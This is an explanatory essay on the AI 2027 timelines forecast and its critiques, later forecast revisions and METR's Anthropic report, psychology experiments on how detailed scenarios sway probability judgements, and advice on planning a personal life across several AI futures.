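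titotal objected most strongly to people "basing life decisions on them, as I have seen happen for AI2027", where "them" meant poorly founded models. The critique recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warns against choices that would be ruinous if the forecast were wrong.

### The authors' reply

The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length towards the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the poor fit with the past largely to a programming error. Correcting it pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After the team also dealt with problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made some improvements of its own, Lifland's median in the simpler method went from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027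 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

However, they defended the steep curve and thought they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long people take. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. They also argued that long projects repeatedly use the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

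The team responded to the nanosecond problem by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That removes the absurdity, but it also means the date depends heavily on the doubling time and on how quickly it shrinks, and nobody had measured the rate of shrinkage well. If each doubling were 8% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the 45-month limit would become 56 months. The team used 8% as the central estimate in their next model.

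They also rejected the idea that people can keep such forecasts out of their lives. Lifland gave the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before she graduates might accept the risk and go. If she ignores AI altogether, she is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. Lifland would rather use a flawed model, adjusted by judgement, than judgement alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a similar view while accepting much of the critique.

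Both sides advise against plans that would be disastrous if a forecast were wrong. They disagree about which outcomes a plan must allow for, and the team insists that AGI within a few years is one of them. The critique considerably weakened the claim that the model supported 2027 in particular, but did little to weaken the claim that 2027 was possible.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, and some of its conclusions as pure science fiction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article from January 2026, also quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray. He thought AI would need many more practical skills before such a scenario could come true, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. *AI 2027* is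 fiction in form, and nobody can yet test the parts about superintelligence, but its early chapters contain dozens of numbers with dates attached that anyone can compare with events.

### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo made that comparison themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, which was 1 if the quantity had grown as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it had grown half as fast. They then grouped the predictions by type and combined the groups in several ways, which gave results between 58% and 66%. They concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they thought these figures were a worse guide to the overall pace.

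The results varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the leading company in the story reached in June.
- METR's time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph.

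Most of the predictions without numbers had held up, such as coding agents that work more like employees.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speedup of software research, which drives the scenario, had reached only 17% of its predicted level by the team's own estimate. One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction, and argued that this was important evidence. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but a company can earn a lot from its models without using them to make research much faster.

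In July the team raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August to a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the August rise may be because they had stopped counting the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. They also acknowledged some clear misses. China hadn't merged its AI projects, and the leading companies' security was weaker than in the story. Their largest error was predicting a rise in public concern about AI, which the survey they used to track it didn't show.

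### Forecasts that moved both ways

The forecasts themselves are easy to misread because the team changed milestones along the way. The main ones since late 2025, in the order they are likely to arrive, are:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder of the original model.
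- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to AGI.

In December 2025 the team released a new model, and Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. Newspapers reported that he had delayed his forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared the old modal year with new medians. Some had also mistaken the dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's more cautious settings. Kokotajlo's timelines had lengthened, but by much less than a comparison of 2027 with the newspapers' 2034 date for superintelligence would suggest.

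Then the forecasts moved the other way. Each date below is the forecaster's median:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
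| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. METR had improved its test, and new models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. One of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Even with exponential growth, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

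By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in the time horizon, since nobody knew what length corresponded to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model, which also includes AI's effect on research, gave an earlier date.

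The uplift method's result depends heavily on the starting value. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.2 gives a date in 2029, and starting at 4 gives late 2027. People seem to overrate their own gains. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times.

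Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

From August, the AI Futures Project also stated that its forecasts assumed development would go as fast as technically possible. Until then, some of its forecasters had made that assumption and others hadn't thought much about it. Governments or companies could decide to slow down, so the later dates are not quite predictions of what will happen.

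### Inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic, where they interviewed staff and saw unreleased models' results, as well as data on training and computing power. On November 5 they reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers.

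In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same figure.) Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistants don't increase. They put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although in February software uplift had been far behind. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the team's, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance.

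The team then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in ability on software research | July or December 2027 |
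| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |

All of them concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. They called for an urgent pause or slowdown because they thought companies were not on track to make such a system safe.

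The methods are not fully independent, because several start from Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. The earliest date is the least secure, because it relies on the small share of a model's simulated futures that fit the new evidence, which the model had predicted badly. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

### What sceptics answered

METR was itself uncertain about the speed-up, which it thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. METR also acknowledged that the figure might understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. It saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress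 over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the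 public, which gave it an interest in appearing both fast and careful.

Public data was less conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. It traced this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, an advance that may happen only once. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which came out before the METR report, concluded that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

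The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was one jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue this. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the report and thought people who were should have changed their minds months earlier. But he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting by treating full superintelligence that year as the default.

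The METR report is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one leading company. It is weaker evidence for any particular month in 2027, because small differences in how the acceleration continues would change the date a lot.

### A plan for a slower future

The same team had already described a deliberate slowdown of AI in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026. Plan A is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was an attempt to predict. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to ban rapid self-improvement by AI, and each can verify that the other is complying. Companies publish their research, and several countries develop AI of similar ability. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power built since the deal began, so that neither can use it to race ahead. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and stays there while researchers work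 on safety, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

The team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. If it does, Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures give roughly a 4% to 17% chance that the world takes this route and avoids total catastrophe. Plan A is a proposal rather than a forecast, so the year 2040 in the title doesn't mean that the team now expects superintelligence much later.

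Plan A would not protect an ordinary career either. The economy doubles about once a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work, while the rest live comfortably on a public dividend. Someone who starts long professional training in 2026 would finish it when there is little demand for her work, even though the slowdown worked as intended.

### What the swings mean for a ten-year plan

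Someone who made a ten-year plan in January 2026 using Lifland's median for the automated coder, early 2032, would have expected about six years of fairly ordinary work. They could have finished a degree and built up savings in that time, then had four years to adapt. By November, Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027, which cut the first stage of the plan from six years to less than two.

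A person might have taken the date from the title of AI 2027 in April 2025 and decided not to save for the years after it. That plan would have looked reckless the following January, when newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped into the 2030s, and farsighted in November, when the forecasters returned to 2027. The person would have learned nothing new in between, and would have been relying on a year that most of the team thought too early.

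The ranges around the medians were a much steadier basis for planning. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. Every median the two had given for the automated coder since December fell inside Lifland's range. A plan that worked across that whole range would not have needed rewriting each time the medians changed. Mowshowitz likewise advised in November having a plan that works whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.

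The milestones also describe events inside AI companies, which could come well before other employers change whom they hire. The team's dates apply only if nobody slows development, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a voluntary slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even without a slowdown, the November forecast gives a 35% to 65% chance that no AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the start of 2028. In that case, anyone who had planned only as far as 2027 would still have most of the ten years to pay for.

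## Experiments on how detailed scenarios affect judgement

Adding an event to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely or leaves its probability unchanged, but psychologists have found that it can make the scenario seem more likely.

The rule at stake is the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. A story with many steps therefore can't be more probable than its least probable step. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, although no single step looks doubtful. At 90% per step the chance is still only 35%, and it takes about 93% per step to reach even odds.

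### The forecasters in Istanbul

Psychologists call a judgement that breaks this rule a conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, looked for it among people who predict things for a living. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's average was more than three times as high. A question about oil, and another that students answered about a flood, gave smaller differences in the same direction:

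| Judges | Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia invades Poland) |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California causes it) |

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people give a higher probability to a cause and an outcome happening together when the cause seems to explain the outcome well. They tested this with a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. Another version asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age. Each fact was as likely as before, but the age no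 longer helped to explain the heart attack, and only 29% made the mistake.

Each forecaster at Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the higher estimates may have been reasonable. Nick Tarleton, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007), a LessWrong post about the fallacy, suggested that mentioning an invasion could alert forecasters to a likely route to the crisis that the others had overlooked. Those who read about Poland would then be right to give a higher number, and the other group's estimate would be too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Similarly, when someone's estimate for AGI rises after she reads a scenario, the story may have misled her or shown her something she had missed.

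### How easily the error goes away

Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to provoke errors, so their figures don't show how often people make them in daily life. In one version of the heart attack question, students estimated percentages of the men surveyed, and 65% broke the rule. When students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. When they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. A reader could apply this method to an AI scenario by imagining 100 possible futures and counting those in which AGI arrives by 2030, then those in which it arrives by 2030 and also starts an arms race.

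Offering participants money has had mixed effects on their errors. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (2018) cites an experiment in which payment cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. But when Tversky and Kahneman offered $25 for a winning bet on rolls of a die, 65% chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter one on offer also won, compared with 62% when no real money was at stake.

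Some of the errors may be random. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) uses data from 83 people who estimated the chances of ordinary weather, such as wind, cloud, or both. They broke the rule in 49% of 996 answers, which the paper explains as sound reasoning disturbed by random error. If two probabilities are close, a small error will often put them in the wrong order. But random errors tend to cancel out in a group's average, so they are a poor explanation for a threefold gap between two groups of forecasters.

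### Imagining an outcome

A story can also change a judgement just by making the reader picture how it ends. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change how many games they predicted the team would win.

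Earlier researchers had thought that such effects arose because explaining an event leads people to build a chain of causes. Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

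The effect extends to people's own lives. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Imagining either event strengthened their belief that it could happen to them. The exercise also affected whether they later complied with a request. Sherman, Cialdini, Reynolds and colleagues list several other experiments with similar results, and later work found that imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect. But an outcome that is hard to picture may come to seem less likely when people try to picture it. Similarly, *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* found that mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

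If this carries over to AI, people who talk about one scenario every week will come to find it more likely even if they learn nothing new. A future in which offices slowly reorganize their work over 30 years has few scenes to picture, and could seem less likely for that reason alone.

### Experiments with AI in the story

Few experiments have tested how detailed scenarios affect judgement about AI, and their results are less clear. In a March 2024 survey described by UC Merced, Menon and Zhang told different groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Menon concluded that beliefs about automation are hard to change. Similarly, four months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left both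 sides' views roughly unchanged. But Menon and Zhang's survey used a short description with a year attached, so it is a weak test of how a long, gripping story affects judgement.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment on 42 members of a LessWrong chat channel. About half first imagined that they were the American president and had just learned of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries, and imagining the crisis seems to have raised the estimates. With so few participants, the result could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, imagining a conflict led people to expect more cooperation, which doesn't fit the simple theory that people come to expect whatever they imagine.

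Personal stories may affect people more. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a system in which an AI and a user write a scenario together, based on the user's own life. The system made distant policy risks feel closer than a fixed text did. However, each experiment used only one fixed text for comparison, and the design can't separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of helping to write the story. A risk can also feel closer without seeming more probable. AI's role in the study was to co-write the scenarios, so the result is more about how a future is presented than about the future of AI.

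The conjunction fallacy has been tested even less in judgements about AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects to how the institute described its "rapid" scenario, which received an average of 23%. The description includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. If 23% were the probability of all this happening, each item on the list would need a probability of at least 23%. The panel gave no such probability, so its members may have been consistent. To find out whether combining the items misled them, the institute would have to show the full list to one group and single items to another, as Tversky and Kahneman did with Poland.

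The same post cites an earlier survey by the institute in which a change in wording altered the estimated probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Adding a detail has a small effect by comparison.

### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Scenario planners have long argued that comparing several futures keeps people from giving too much weight to any one of them. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on the method, all on students.

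Two of the three experiments found opposite effects of scenarios on confidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had business students give ranges within which they expected quantities such as a profit margin to fall. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which means they had become less sure. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students for long-range forecasts of quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. Schoemaker's students chose topics they knew, which may explain the difference, but his study also lacked a control group.

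The third experiment was about framing bias, the tendency for people's choices to change with the wording of the same facts, for instance lives saved instead of lives lost. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias among 252 management students. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated that quality themselves.

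Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts in three workshops where American transport agencies were deciding which roads, ports and railways to invest in over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario, with a written story, a video and a group discussion. In the afternoon, the experts compared several scenarios. They gave their opinions before the workshop and again during it.

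At a workshop at an ocean port, experts revised 69.5% of their judgements when they compared several scenarios, but their average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. The revisions had a clearer direction in the morning session. When an investment was useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the revisions were in its favour, and when it was wasteful, 69% were against it. Experts who had been certain beforehand revised only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall.

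After seeing several scenarios, experts at another workshop also became more willing to keep their options open. The share of answers favouring the least flexible choice, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. Support for one of the more flexible choices rose from 12% to 23%. The workshop had no control group, and the experts had just discussed which investments suited each scenario, so they may have favoured the answers the exercise seemed to call for.

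Other experiments also found that scenarios change what people choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), people picked a plan for managing a fishery using either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose plans that worked across the whole range of futures, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. *Overcoming strategic persistence* found that players of a business game who had imagined several futures were better at dropping a strategy that had stopped working.

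None of these experiments used AI scenarios or followed people for years to see whether their decisions turned out well. By analogy, someone who has read only *AI 2027* is like the transport experts at lunchtime, who had just considered one future and come to favour whatever suited it. Reading a slower scenario as well probably won't improve her estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, but it might make her less willing to commit to one date.

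### Burdensome details and the case for detail

Yudkowsky, who is deeply worried about superintelligence, warned in 2007 against detailed stories about the future. He wanted readers to feel every added detail as a burden and to ask how the writer could know it. If a futurist describes a war that begins when China rejects a treaty on nanotechnology, the reader should ask why it has to be China. Evidence that such a war is possible supports only that part of the story, even though the writer presents all the details together.

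He suggested counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a 1 in 2 chance has one bit of improbability, and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has four. If the claims are independent, together they have five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance of both being true. He thought people go wrong because they average the two claims, so that a plausible detail seems to make up for an implausible one.

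One reply is that nobody expects the whole story to come true. A commenter, Richard, wrote under the post that detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen", and that many people can't follow an abstract warning without an example. On that reading, the probability that matters to a household is that of the outcome by any route. Suppose the ten-step story, with its 10.7% chance, leads to mass unemployment, and four other independent routes are equally likely to lead there. The chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵, or about 43%.

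Tversky and Kahneman observed that people who judge by scenarios tend to overestimate how likely an outcome is when it needs one chain of likely steps, and to underestimate it when it can happen in many unlikely ways. A vivid story about AI could therefore make readers too confident in the particular route it describes and not confident enough that AI will cause serious disruption in some way. Readers could also underestimate the chance of delay, which could come from a war, a shortage of chips, a treaty or a technical obstacle.

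Another reply is that the steps of a scenario are often correlated, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a figure. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of the ten steps is 95% likely, and a 25% chance that it is slow, in which case each is 35% likely. Each step then has an overall probability of 80%, but the chance of all ten is 0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰, or about 45%, rather than the 11% given by 0.8¹⁰. The lower figure is right only if each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account, so a critic who multiplies probabilities has to say whether theirs do.

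Detail also makes mistakes easier to find. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They wrote that a hypothesis "must risk refutation to be valuable". Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* only because it predicted numbers for specific dates.

Sometimes a detail ought to raise a reader's estimate. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post, Hastings, gave a very long number and stated that it had a factor beginning with 2. Checking this would take years of computing time, so a careful reader would have some doubt. Hastings then named the factor. This second statement is more specific, but anyone with a computer can confirm it in seconds and become nearly certain of both. The conjunction rule still holds, because the reader had been unable to work out how probable the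 first statement was. A detail in an AI scenario can help in the same way if the reader can check it, as with a measured growth rate in computing power. If the scenario names the country that steals an AI model in 2027, the reader can't check that detail until the theft happens.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose a way to keep the breadth of scenarios without relying on them to judge probabilities. Tetlock had led a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence, and the best of them scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, and they can only answer narrow questions. Scenarios cover the distant future but don't show which version of it will happen.

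Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing several scenarios and then finding early signs that would distinguish them. Planners turn each sign into a question precise enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what it means. In their example, "Will I fall in love?" fails this test, while a question about marrying a named person within a year passes. Forecasters then answer a varied cluster of questions for each scenario, and planners track how the answers change. Because people who have pictured a future tend to see evidence for it everywhere, each cluster should include questions that could count against the scenario.

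*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) was an early attempt to link crowd forecasts of current trends to scenarios for 2025. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman have since developed the idea into a five-step procedure for RAND and Metaculus, called *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They break each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals those forces would produce, and choose forecasting questions by how much the answers would help a decision. When an answer contradicts an assumption, they revise the scenario. They have tried the procedure on how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. They describe the approach as exploratory and have not yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

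Suppose a programmer is trying to judge whether a fast or a slow scenario is more likely. As a sign of the fast one, she picks a fall of at least 10% in the official number of American software developers by the end of 2027. She thinks this fall is 60% likely in the fast scenario and 20% likely in the slow one. If *f* is the probability of the fast scenario, the probability of the fall is 0.6*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*). A public forecast of 40% for the fall would then imply that *f* is now 50%. If the fall occurs, *f* rises to 75%, and if it doesn't, *f* drops to 33%.

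Neither result would be conclusive, and both depend on her guesses of 60% and 20%. More signs would help only if they were different in kind. Falling pay for programmers would add little evidence, because a recession could cause both that and the original sign.

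## Advice on planning a life across several AI futures

Several writers have published advice on how to plan a personal life around the likelihood of different AI futures. Most of them, including some who expect superintelligence soon, recommend changing less than a worried reader might expect, but their reasons and exceptions differ.

### A normal life, even under threat

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz answered a long list of questions from people worried about AI. He thought that AGI, if it came reasonably soon, would very likely destroy everything of value, yet his main advice was that a normal life is still worth living. He argued that people can't trade away much of an ordinary future for something equally good if the world ends. They can take a big trip early, but each further treat brings less pleasure while the bills add up. Even the most extreme timelines he had seen left enough years for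 those bills to come due. He also expected a life of pure fun to feel empty within about a year.

Mowshowitz advised readers to save nearly as much as they otherwise would, have children if they want them, stay in their jobs for now, and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 and intends to repay it if the world still exists will need the money by then, so the loan doesn't make them much richer. Critics sometimes ask pessimists why they haven't burned their bridges. Mowshowitz called this criticism a very bad reason to burn them, since most pessimists aren't certain of disaster, and someone who puts its chance at 40% thinks there is a 60% chance they will need those bridges.

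One of his answers, learning to code, has aged badly. He reasoned that if AI wiped out the demand for programmers, they would have bigger things to worry about. By June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* listed coding among the skills with an uncertain future, alongside routine office work. Programmers could lose their jobs years before anything worse happens, and they would still need an income during that time.

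### Why Kaufman plans for the dullest future

In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman came to a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He works on detecting new pathogens and thought AI could cause serious changes within two to five years. His plans at work reflect this. He wants a detection system in place quickly because AI could help attackers design pathogens, and he expects AI to speed up the computing side of the job more than the building of partnerships.

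At home he has mostly ignored it. He looked at past returns and electricity prices when he decided to buy more solar panels. He books dance gigs a year or more ahead, saves for retirement, and is raising his children for what he calls the world of the recent past.

He defends this by pointing out that most futures with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter how much he saved or how well he prepared his children. His choices make the most difference if AI turns out to be only about as important as the internet, so he plans for that future even though he expects a bigger change.

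He makes some exceptions. He would think hard about AI if his children were old enough to choose careers, or if he and his wife were deciding whether to have another child. He puts up with wrist and other joint problems a little longer than he otherwise would, because treatment means discomfort now for a benefit spread over many years, and medicine may soon improve. He is also wary of tying up money, and suspects the solar panels were a mistake for that reason.

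### Adding up the futures

Kaufman's argument suggests a rule for private decisions. List the possible futures, multiply the probability of each by the difference the choice would make there, and add the results:

value of a choice = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of a future and *d* is how much better or worse off the choice would make the person in that future. A future in which the choice makes no difference adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is.

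In this example, saving a few months' pay as a cash reserve reduces enjoyment now by 1 unit. The reserve is worth nothing in a catastrophe or in a world of abundance, 10 units if AI slowly disrupts the job market, and 3 if little changes, because people would still lose jobs and boilers would still break. The table compares two people who agree on these invented values but disagree about how likely each future is.

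| Future | Worth of the reserve | Moderate's probability | Contribution | Pessimist's probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 20% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Abundance | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Slow disruption | 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Little changes | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 3% | 0.09 |
| Total, less the cost of 1 | | | **+3.6** | | **−0.21** |

The moderate should build the reserve, but the pessimist, narrowly, should not. If they had applied Kaufman's argument loosely, both would have ignored catastrophe and abundance and considered only the other two futures, where the reserve is clearly worth having. But they have to go without something to build it in all four futures, so the more probability they put on futures where the reserve is useless, the more likely they are to get nothing in return. With these values, the reserve is worth building if slow disruption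 and little change have a combined probability above about 13%.

Kaufman's shortcut works exactly when two options involve the same sacrifice. Suppose the moderate has already decided to put the money aside and is choosing between cash and a locked deposit worth 4 units in slow disruption and 8 if little changes. Both are worthless in the other two futures, so only the relative likelihood of slow disruption and little change matters, and the pessimist should make the same choice. Kaufman's patience with his wrists shows that he takes sacrifices into account when they are large. He would feel the discomfort of treatment in every future but enjoy the full benefit only in the slower ones.

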